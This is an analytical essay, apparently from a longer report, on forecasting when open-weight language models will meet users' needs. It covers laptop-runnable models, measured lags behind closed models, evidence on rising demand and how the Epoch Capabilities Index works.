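*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares open-weight models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro between May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. For five dates in that period, the article lists the smartest model that fitted on the laptop and produced at least five tokens a second, with its score on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index.

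| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The dip in March 2025 looks like an error, since Qwen 2.5 72B was still available. Most of the later rise came from changes in design. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, so a laptop can run it at a comfortable speed. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which a volunteer compressed into 80.8 GB. Better training also helped. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B takes up 15 GB and scored 46, one point less than DeepSeek's model.

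The article describes this progress as a doubling every 10.7 months and projects a score of about 75 by May 2027. These figures are inconsistent, because a score of 47 growing at that rate would reach 102 after a year. Doubling also means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. A straight line through the first and last scores rises by 18.5 points a year and would reach about 65 or 66 by then. Artificial Analysis tested the uncompressed models, so the versions that fit on the laptop perform worse than their scores in the table, by 1 to 3 points with ordinary compression and somewhat more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

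### Forecasts for laptops and gaming PCs

Pateder forecasts that a much cheaper machine, a laptop with 16 GB of memory, will be able to run a model at Fable 5's level by early 2029. Pateder draws three lines on the Artificial Analysis index: one for the frontier, one for the best open-weight models (which Pateder assumes trail by about four months), and one for models that an average laptop could run. Extending the lines gives a date for each combination of capability and memory. Pateder also assumes that laptops themselves don't improve, which makes the dates later than they might otherwise be.

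These dates refer to benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, until late 2029 or early 2030. Adding time seems justified, because *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This difference of about four months is for open models in general and may well be larger for small ones.

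Forecasts for gaming PCs are more optimistic. In August 2026 Yuchen Jin, in a post shared by Hesamation (2026), predicted that they would run Fable 5-class models at a decent speed by the end of 2027. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model that matches the open-weight GLM-5.2 by late 2027. Osman relies on the "densing law", an empirical pattern in which the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every three and a half months. Going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on the card would take just over four halvings, or about 15 months, slightly less than the 18 months Osman allows. The pattern comes from 51 base models on five benchmarks, and it may not hold for future models or for long coding jobs.

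On one index, Osman's forecast almost came true within months. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reported in August that this 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind GLM-5.2 and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its predecessor had scored 46 in April. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives Fable 5's June score as 60. If these scores are comparable and keep rising at the same rate, a model of this size would reach Fable 5's level early in 2027, two years before Pateder's date. Hardware explains some of that difference, because 27 billion parameters take up nearly 15 GB even when compressed, and a 16 GB laptop also needs memory for the text being processed and for other programs.

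Either small models are improving much faster than the forecasters assumed, or the index overstated their performance. We can't tell which from later scores, because the index seems to have changed its tests since August. In November Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a new small model, Inkling 2 Mini, a score of 20, and HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場* reports the same score for Qwen 3.8 27B, down from 52. Checking a forecast stated in points on the old version now requires someone to keep running that version.

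Tests on ordinary work are less flattering to the models than the August scores. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory, using up to 138 checks with known answers. The models passed nearly all the routine checks, such as extracting data from sentences and writing small functions. The smallest model did worse on more exact work, getting two of six text-matching patterns and five of eight database queries right.

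Letting it reason before answering fixed all the database queries, but the same setting cut the largest model's working functions from ten out of ten to five and raised its running time from 51 seconds to 14 minutes. Willison likewise found that Qwen 3.8 27B, though excellent, "defaults to wildly overthinking things". Lasn's samples are small and Gemma 4 is not the strongest model of its size, so stronger models of that size may do better. Still, the failures are in tasks that many office workers and programmers do every week.

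### From easy requests to satisfied users

An open model could handle most requests and still not be enough for most users. Suppose 100 people make 20 requests each, and a model handles 95% of the 2,000 requests. If the 100 failures all belong to five specialists, the other 95 people get everything they asked for. If the failures are spread evenly, every person has one request that fails. A study that counts requests without tracking who made them can't show which case is closer to the truth.

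Some failures matter much more than others when a person decides which product to buy. An accountant might ask for help with nineteen emails and one error in a client's accounts, and choose a model based on how well it handles the error. After paying for that model, the accountant has little reason to use another one for the emails. Pateder describes a $20 monthly subscription as practically unlimited, so the easy requests cost nothing extra. Most users could therefore stay with closed models even if most requests were easy.

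Defenders of the view can reply that nobody has to use one model for everything. In *When will running reasonably powerful LLMs locally be realistic/achievable*, a discussion among programmers, one developer describes running simple work on a local model and sending advanced work to a frontier one. The developer's cheap subscription runs out quickly, so handling simple requests locally saves more of it for hard ones. Companies that pay by the amount of text have a stronger incentive to do this. According to Understanding AI, Airbnb's chief executive has said that the firm relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it is fast, cheap and good enough. In a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, sorting requests automatically cut costs by 59%, even though the sorting was right only 80% of the time.

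This reply supports the claim about uses, which is the one Grogan and Raffel make. It gives less support to a claim about users, since the developer in that discussion still pays for a closed model, as would anyone else with a few hard requests. Sorting requests also requires a person or program to recognise the hard ones before seeing the answer. Lasn could spot the faulty database queries because the correct results were already written down, but people who ask a model for help usually don't have the answer yet.

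## The view that open models follow closed ones at a measurable lag

The performance users demand is hard to measure, but they can often say when a closed model first did what they needed. A software firm may remember the month it started assigning routine bug fixes to Claude. If open-weight models reach every level of performance a steady number of months after closed ones, the firm can add that number to the date to forecast when an open-weight model will be good enough, without scoring its needs. With a lag of four months, open-weight models would meet a need in October that a closed model first met in June.

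RedMonk's threshold, which closed models reached in November 2025, allows a rough check of the lag. A lag of four months would put open models there in March 2026, and a lag of six months would put them there in May. Both dates are within a month of April, the earlier of RedMonk's own two dates, but at least three months before August, the later one.

The rule is enough by itself only for needs that a closed model has already met. For any other need, the forecaster must also predict when closed models will meet it. The lag must also be steady enough to project forward. Several analysts have tried to measure the lag.

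### Reading the lag and the score gap from a chart

On a chart of scores against dates, the best closed score so far forms a staircase that rises whenever a new closed model beats the record. The best open-weight score forms a second staircase, usually below the first. The score gap is the vertical distance between them on a given date, and the lag is the horizontal distance between them at a given score.

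In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the open and closed frontiers on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka measured the lag as 93 days, counting from September 1, when Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to score at least 337.

A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap of 31 points on an unfamiliar scale, but it doesn't show how much closed models improve each month. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the closed frontier and guessed six. That was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If closed models start gaining twice as many points a month, the same lag means a score gap twice as large.

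### Epoch AI's estimates

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME reported that Epoch's researchers had studied the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models going back to 2018. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

By October 2025, Epoch AI had used its Capabilities Index to estimate a much shorter lag. It plotted the highest scores to date for open and closed models from January 2023 onwards and, where it could, measured how much later open models reached each score. The lag averaged 3.5 months, which its headline rounds to three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

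Individual lags varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. A forecaster who added 3.5 months to GPT-4's March 2023 release date would have expected an open-weight equivalent more than ten months too early.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, with an average score gap of 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it outscored the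 closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

The 5% rule is generous because an open-weight model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The eight-point score gap also suggests a longer lag, since it is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The 5% rule explains part of the discrepancy because it shortens the lag but doesn't affect the score gap.

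These three estimates are weak evidence of a trend in the lag. The apparent fall from a year to three months is at least partly due to a change of method, because the October 2025 average also covers 2023 and 2024, the years in which the earlier report had found a lag of about a year. The later rise to four months is within the October estimate's margin of error, and one of the two figures is an average over scores while the other is an average over days.

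Epoch AI says even its latest estimate of the lag may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. The second reason matters less for this forecast, since users can't come to depend on an unreleased model.

Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) support the concern about benchmarks. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5, but the model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked unflattering ones after seeing the results. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag also depends on the kind of work. In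 October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for hacking.

### Why the lag grows between releases

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka gives its lag on that day as 64 days, because Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on September 1. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. The lag would have grown by the same amount even if Anthropic and OpenAI had released nothing in November.

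The lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If no other open-weight model took the lead before K3.1 Pro, the lag would have grown to about six months, then dropped to 64 days.

The lag is smallest on the day a new leading open-weight model is released, then grows daily until the next one. If each new leader arrives 64 days behind closed models and 100 days after the previous one, the lag averages 114 days and peaks at 164. Raschka's release-day figures will therefore show a smaller lag than a day-by-day average such as Epoch AI's, even if both use the same scores. News reports that quote a lag soon after a major open-weight release will make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

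### How long a user has to wait

Release-day lags can also mislead by understating how long users waited for a given level of performance. Raschka found Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release, but that is the lag behind GPT-4o, a newer closed model than GPT-4 with performance close to Llama's. Someone who had needed GPT-4's level since March 2023 had to wait 16 months for Llama 3.1 405B to reach it.

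Even on a single scale, the lag depends on how it is counted. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model with a higher score, gives a lag of five months. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so users who needed its level of performance had waited about eight months for an open model. These scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the models could be wrong, but the two ways of counting would still give different lags.

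The forecasting rule requires the waiting time because the user's need is fixed before the open-weight model arrives. Most published lags instead start from an open-weight model's score and look back to when closed models first reached it. This gives the shortest wait for any need that the model newly meets, and it understates longer waits most when closed models advance in big, infrequent jumps.

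Claude Fable 5 provides a test of the rule for users who need the performance of a particular model. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and an average lag of four months would have put its open-weight equal in early October. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on November 4 at the latest, less than a month after the predicted date. K3.1 Pro's own release-day lag of 64 days would have put the date in mid-August. An error of a few weeks is small compared with the errors of many years that the trajectory map can produce when supply and demand grow at similar rates, but this is one case on one index.

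### Catching up in three eras

The estimates so far treat the lag as roughly constant. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is shrinking fast. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries. They reason that every set of benchmarks eventually becomes too easy, so they divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each.

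Within each era, they express each model's result on a benchmark as a percentage of the best result, then average the benchmarks with equal weight. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the open-weight Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. They then measure how long open-weight models took to overtake the era's first closed model.

| Era | What the benchmarks test | First closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time taken |
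|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | School mathematics, short programs, general knowledge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Competition mathematics, specialist exam questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, 2025 onwards | Software engineering, web research, other computer work | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

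The first catch-up time starts in March 2023, when OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo available to developers. Each era's catch-up time is about half the previous era's, a pattern Cloutier and colleagues call remarkably consistent. If the pattern continued, the next era's catch-up time would be a little over two months.

The trend rests on only three points, which depend on choices that could have gone differently. The last closed leader of the first era was GPT-4o, and by Cloutier and colleagues' scores, DeepSeek V3 matched it in December 2024, after about seven and a half months. Measuring the first lag from GPT-4o would make the sequence 7.5, 8.5 and 4.8 months, which does not halve at each step. In the agentic era, they also timed GPT-5.2, which GLM-5.2 took six months to pass. GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, but they start the era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more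 reliable.

Measuring from the first closed model of each era is at least consistent, but it depends on a judgment about when each era begins. Claude Code, which in their account made AI agents succeed, became generally available in May 2025, six months before Opus 4.5. The choice of open-weight models also matters. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was already ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2024, about six weeks before Llama 3.1 405B was released. Six weeks would barely change a lag of 17 months, but in the agentic era it would cut the catch-up time by almost a third.

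Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that picking a single best model at any time is subjective, but say their picks reflect the consensus among experts. They also warn that developers train for public benchmarks. The open-weight Kimi K3 beats the closed Fable 5 on their agentic tests, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. This complicates using their catch-up times to forecast sufficiency, because an open-weight model can overtake a closed one by their measure while users still prefer the closed one.

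They also consider the objection that closed developers now spend longer on safety testing, so their models are already old at release, when the measured lag begins. They reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, and they estimate a shorter delay of 114 days for Fable 5.

Their description of a cycle may be more useful to a forecaster than the halving. In it, a closed developer finds a new way to make models more capable and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. If this is right, the lag depends on the kind of need as well as the date. Open-weight models should quickly meet needs that only require refining existing methods, and take longer to meet those that require a capability closed developers have just discovered. In January 2025 the first DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind on the reasoning tests, and DeepSeek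 needed four more months to close that gap.

### The forecast for December 3, 2026

In mid-2026 Dborin, of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to a chart circulating on Twitter that showed how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the extended line reached zero around December 3, 2026, about six months away. Dborin joked that readers should cash in their pensions and spend the time left to civilization on a remote island.

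Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis publishes results. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, it had grown moderately. Dborin concluded that the answer depends on the measure. Open models might be about to catch up, or they might be staying five months behind and perhaps slipping, so Dborin never fully believed the date in the title.

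On the day itself, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. This is the right figure to compare with the forecast because Dborin also measured the lag month by month, not only on release days. It is about three months longer than Dborin's estimate from the fitted line and almost two months shorter than the one from the flat average.

The comparison is not exact, because the two analysts used different indexes. Dborin's line used the Intelligence Index, which changed in the meantime. In June yaroslavvb used version 4.1, and by December Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* listed version 5.0.1. Raschka used the company's Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one scale. Still, the forecast failed on both indexes. A lag of zero requires an open-weight model to equal or beat every closed one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was also three points behind in Willison's figures for the Intelligence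 Index.

A fitted line like this depends heavily on the last few releases. By yaroslavvb's count, only 23 of 324 open-weight models had set a new open-weight record on the Intelligence Index. The lag was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. A straight line from DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches zero in September 2026, while one from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2 reaches zero around the end of March 2027, so one extra release moves the date by more than six months. Dborin's line used more than two points, so a single release would have moved it less, but few releases were available.

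The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. A straight line that falls to zero continues below it, which would mean open-weight models leading by a month, then two, then a year. The record of developers copying a leader's methods gives no reason to expect them to overtake it at the same pace. The halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe would keep shrinking the lag without ever eliminating it. Both curves fit a period of falling lags reasonably well, but only the straight line predicts that open models will draw level.

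Mozilla's figures of September 2026 support a similar forecast. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's calculation that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, and that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months. Closed models achieve 0.8 of a doubling in that time, so open-weight models are 0.8 of a doubling behind. They gain about 0.075 of a doubling on closed models each month, which would bring them level in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. If closed models also speed up to a doubling every 3.9 months, open-weight models will never draw level.

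## The view that users' demands rise with the best models

Pateder's cooking questions won't need a better model next year, but people also find new things to ask for. On this view, when closed models gain a useful ability, users start to depend on it, and the model that met all their needs last year no longer does.

### How demand can rise when no task gets harder

Suppose a programmer has three kinds of work, which need models that score at least 20, 40 and 60 on some index. The best closed model scores 45, so the programmer uses AI only for the first two kinds, and an open-weight model that scores 42 could do everything the programmer asks. A year later the best closed model scores 65, and the programmer starts using AI for the third kind of work as well. The open-weight model has improved to 55, but it is no longer good enough for this user. The programmer's demand rose because the best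 model became able to do the third kind of work, even though the score needed for each kind stayed the same.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) puts the same idea into a formula for the price p that users will pay per token:

p = ωf(q) − δt

Here q is the model's quality, t is the number of tokens sold, ω and δ are constants, and f is a function that rises with quality. Better models can do more tasks, so an increase in q raises the price users will pay for a given amount of text. The paper assumes this relationship without testing it. It also allows each gain in quality to add less than the one before, so the formula fits both users who are nearly satisfied with current quality and users who always want more.

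### From chat to coding agents

An early chatbot could write a function for a programmer to paste into a project. A coding agent reads the project's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Few programmers would have said they needed this before a model could do it. By February 2026, the run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, exceeded $2.5 billion, more than double the figure six weeks earlier, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

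Anthropic's total revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $19 billion by March. The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* attributes the growth particularly to Claude Code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the total was about $81 billion by October 31.

People clearly pay for the new ability, but it is harder to tell whether existing users' demands rose. Claude Code's weekly users also doubled in those six weeks, so its revenue grew mostly because more people used it. Many of the new users had probably used a chatbot for programming before, so their move to an agent was a rise in demand, but the company's figures don't separate them from people who hadn't.

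### Lambert on agents and repetitive work

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects closed models to lead wherever users keep bringing new problems. Lambert argues that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. This works best if the tasks resemble what users want done. Anthropic and OpenAI can see such tasks because people bring their jobs to the companies' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The companies might even train directly on users' feedback. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate.

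If Lambert is right, users take harder work to the best agent, and their work helps the developer improve it, which in turn attracts harder work. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't get this feedback from people who run the model on their own machines. But it can also sell access to its own product, which many customers prefer to running the model themselves. In an earlier essay, Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert notes high demand for the coding subscriptions of the open-weight developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These companies presumably get some of the same feedback, from fewer users.

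Lambert expects open models to gain share mainly in repetitive automation, such as routine steps in a company's internal systems. A firm that extracts the same five fields from every invoice doesn't need more performance as the best models improve, so it can look for the cheapest model that is good enough. Lambert thinks small open models could do such work 10 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the best closed ones, although businesses report that closed models are still better at most of it. An agent running on a closed model could also hand open models the steps it repeats tens or hundreds of times, so open models might be used more as tools for closed ones.

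Figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, fit this division of the market. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models handled 13% of the text processed there in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. The figures don't show which tasks the open models did, so the extra traffic may not have been repetitive work. Lambert also admits he was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead by mid-2026, given how much more computing power their developers have. The advantage from users' feedback was therefore still mostly a prediction.

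### What closed developers tell investors

Closed developers say customers come to them for capability. When Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it credited its growth to being "the intelligence platform of choice" for businesses and developers. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites a statement that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published in January 2026 under the title "A business that scales with the value of intelligence".

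Both companies have an interest in this account, since investors will fund expensive new models only if they expect customers to keep wanting them. Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock-market listing also calls its revenue model "pay-for-intelligence", which means charging customers by how much they use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The term would therefore also cover a customer who sent a billion tokens to an old, cheap model. In the prospectus's required list of risks, Anthropic warns that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

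Anthropic's sales figures are better evidence for this view than its slogans. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Customers evidently move to new Claude models quickly. But they may switch even when they don't need the improvement, because a new version often costs about the same as the one it replaces.

Anthropic's revenue growth offers a rough test of this view. It fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi links the slowdown to a period when users found Anthropic's models weaker in practice than rivals' models. If so, some customers switch companies to get the best model. But thezvi also mentions claims that use usually dips in the third quarter, and growth of 145% a quarter could hardly have lasted.

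### How use shifts when a new model appears

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) compares the use of competing models before and after three releases. Its daily data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can access hundreds of models, and cover 249 models between January 11 and April 11, 2025. Each new model gained users quickly, and its use levelled off or grew more slowly within a few weeks.

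When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not at the frontier, was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost users noticeably. It seems to have attracted work that no model had been doing on the platform. Lower prices can therefore create new uses, as new abilities can, and open-weight models are well placed to offer lower prices.

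This design can't prove that a release caused the changes around it, since a large app might have joined OpenRouter in the same week. The platform mainly serves programming tools and role-playing apps, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the study to all of 2025 and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which show individual firms' usage between July 2023 and June 2025. They scored models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaled from 0 to 1, and weighted each model by the tokens it processed. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and from one scoring 0.44 in December. The average price per token stayed roughly constant over the year, at about $1 per million for input and $2 to $4 for output, even though the price of any given level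 of intelligence fell steeply.

In a 2026 follow-up paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis interpret this as firms "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall" (quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*). Buyers could have saved money by staying at the same level of intelligence, but on average they bought more. Like the disk storage that Christensen's computer buyers chose, this may be more than they needed.

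Most use was also of models well below the frontier. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score varied by type of work, from 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science down to 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demand can therefore rise while models that trail the best still meet most of it.

Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of equal measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens fell from 45% in August to 25% in December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was closed but also fast and cheap, and free in one popular coding app, so the fall may not mean that users rejected cheap models.

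They also estimated how use responds to price by comparing companies that host the same open model. When a host's price was 1% lower, it processed about 1.1% more tokens. Some of those tokens came from other hosts, so a price cut across the whole market should raise total use by a smaller percentage. Short-run price cuts are thus unlikely to explain the enormous growth in use, and new abilities could be a cause. But firms may take a year or more to act on lower prices, and day-to-day variation can't capture that delayed response.

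In the Azure records, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% over two years. Even so, most of these firms sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Such a firm is like the accountant who picks a model for one hard task, so a single new ability can raise the model performance it requires for all its work.

### Growing totals and unchanged users

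Total demand can rise steeply even if most users don't change what they use. OpenRouter processed about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 and over 250 billion in April. If every January customer had continued as before, they would have accounted for at most a fifth of April's tokens, and the median across tokens would have reflected the new customers' usage. A few coding companies that use many tokens could have raised that median without anyone else changing models.

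Spending totals have the same weakness. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in 2026 as they had a year earlier (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, 2026). If 100 customers each spent $1 last year, and one now spends $801 while the other 99 still spend $1, the group's spending has also risen ninefold. Anthropic's actual growth was broader, since the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to it rose from about 950 to 11,900. Still, five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026).

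Some users keep using older models when newer ones are available. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes as surprising how often older models keep their users on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy. These users may be satisfied, but they may also stay because testing a replacement takes time and an app built around one model may work badly with another. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studied people who protested against the loss of GPT-4o and likewise found that a replacement model doesn't necessarily preserve the uses people had developed for the old one.

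Those who think demands rise can reply that satisfaction lasts only until users see something better. A programmer who was happy to correct a model's code every few minutes may find this intolerable after working with an agent that needs correcting once an hour. The programmer's threshold has then risen, even though the old model is as good as before. The near one-for-one switch from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet is compatible with this, as is the steep fall in the share of Azure customers using older models after GPT-4o arrived in 2024. But a higher threshold means that users would refuse to go back to the older model, and neither case shows that they would have.

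*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) provides a longer record, tracing 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. It relied on a language model to separate papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then declined. Use peaked four years after release for models from 2019, and a year and a half after release for those from 2023. A model's lifespan, measured as the time its use stayed above half its peak, was 23% shorter for each later release year.

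Release year predicted these changes better than whether a model's weights were open. Scientists can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, so providers' decisions to retire closed models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the data stop at the end of 2025, too early for a 2023 model to have peaked after four years. Trišović reports that the trend holds when models below a minimum age are excluded, but the exact rate for recent models is doubtful. It is also unclear from the data whether scientists needed the newer models or simply used what was current.

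### Who stays and who migrates

If the performance users demand stays flat, they should keep using older models after a release, or switch only to get the same performance for less money. If it rises, they should switch to better models even when older ones are still available at a lower price. Switching at an unchanged price is consistent with both possibilities.

By this standard, the evidence differs by type of work. Programmers on OpenRouter moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release, and used the most capable models on average. Users in the trivia and marketing categories had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model. Legal users changed models quickly, but their switching was not a sign that they used frontier models, because they paid only $0.16 per million input tokens, about a ninth of what users paid for search-engine optimization.

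Even where demand rises, open-weight models may meet it in time. Suppose closed models gain an important new ability every 10 months and open-weight models match it 4 months later. If users come to depend on the ability after one month, open-weight models fall short for 3 months out of every 10. If users take 4 months or longer, open-weight models have the ability by the time users need it. If new abilities instead arrive every 3 months and users depend on them after one, open-weight models always lack at least one ability that users depend on.

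The developers in Fradkin's study adopted new models within weeks, so an open-weight equivalent released four months later would have been late for them. The scientists in Trišović's study were much slower. Their use of the 2023 models peaked after about 18 months, though publishing delays probably account for some of that time. By then, an open-weight equivalent with a four-month lag would have been available for over a year.

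## Whether capability can be measured on one scale

A crossing date exists only if the performance models offer and the performance users demand can be measured on the same scale. For disk drives, that scale was capacity in megabytes. Language models write code, translate, interpret photographs and recall facts, and a new model may improve much more at some of these tasks than at others. A capability index combines performance on different tasks into one number, which is useful for forecasting only if models that score higher are also better at what a given user needs.

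### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Averaging benchmark results would be simpler, but few models have taken the same tests, and any average drops when a hard test replaces an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. One formula predicts the score of any model m on any benchmark b:

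score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope, α_b, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard has a steep slope, so models go from failing most tasks to passing most within a few points of capability. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

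Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. One is WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and the other is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The formula predicts these scores for two models:

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

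The formula can also be solved for capability. A model that scores p on a benchmark has a capability of D_b + ln(p/(1 − p))/α_b. Suppose an open-weight model has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, while a closed model has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. The open-weight model's capability is 145.4 − 5.6, or about 140, and the closed model's is 145.4 + 4.5, or about 150. The closed model is therefore about 10 points ahead, although the two have no test in common.

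Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They looked for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Models that had taken several benchmarks linked the tests to one another. For the current index, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% from each model, because a score near either end gives little information about the model's capability.

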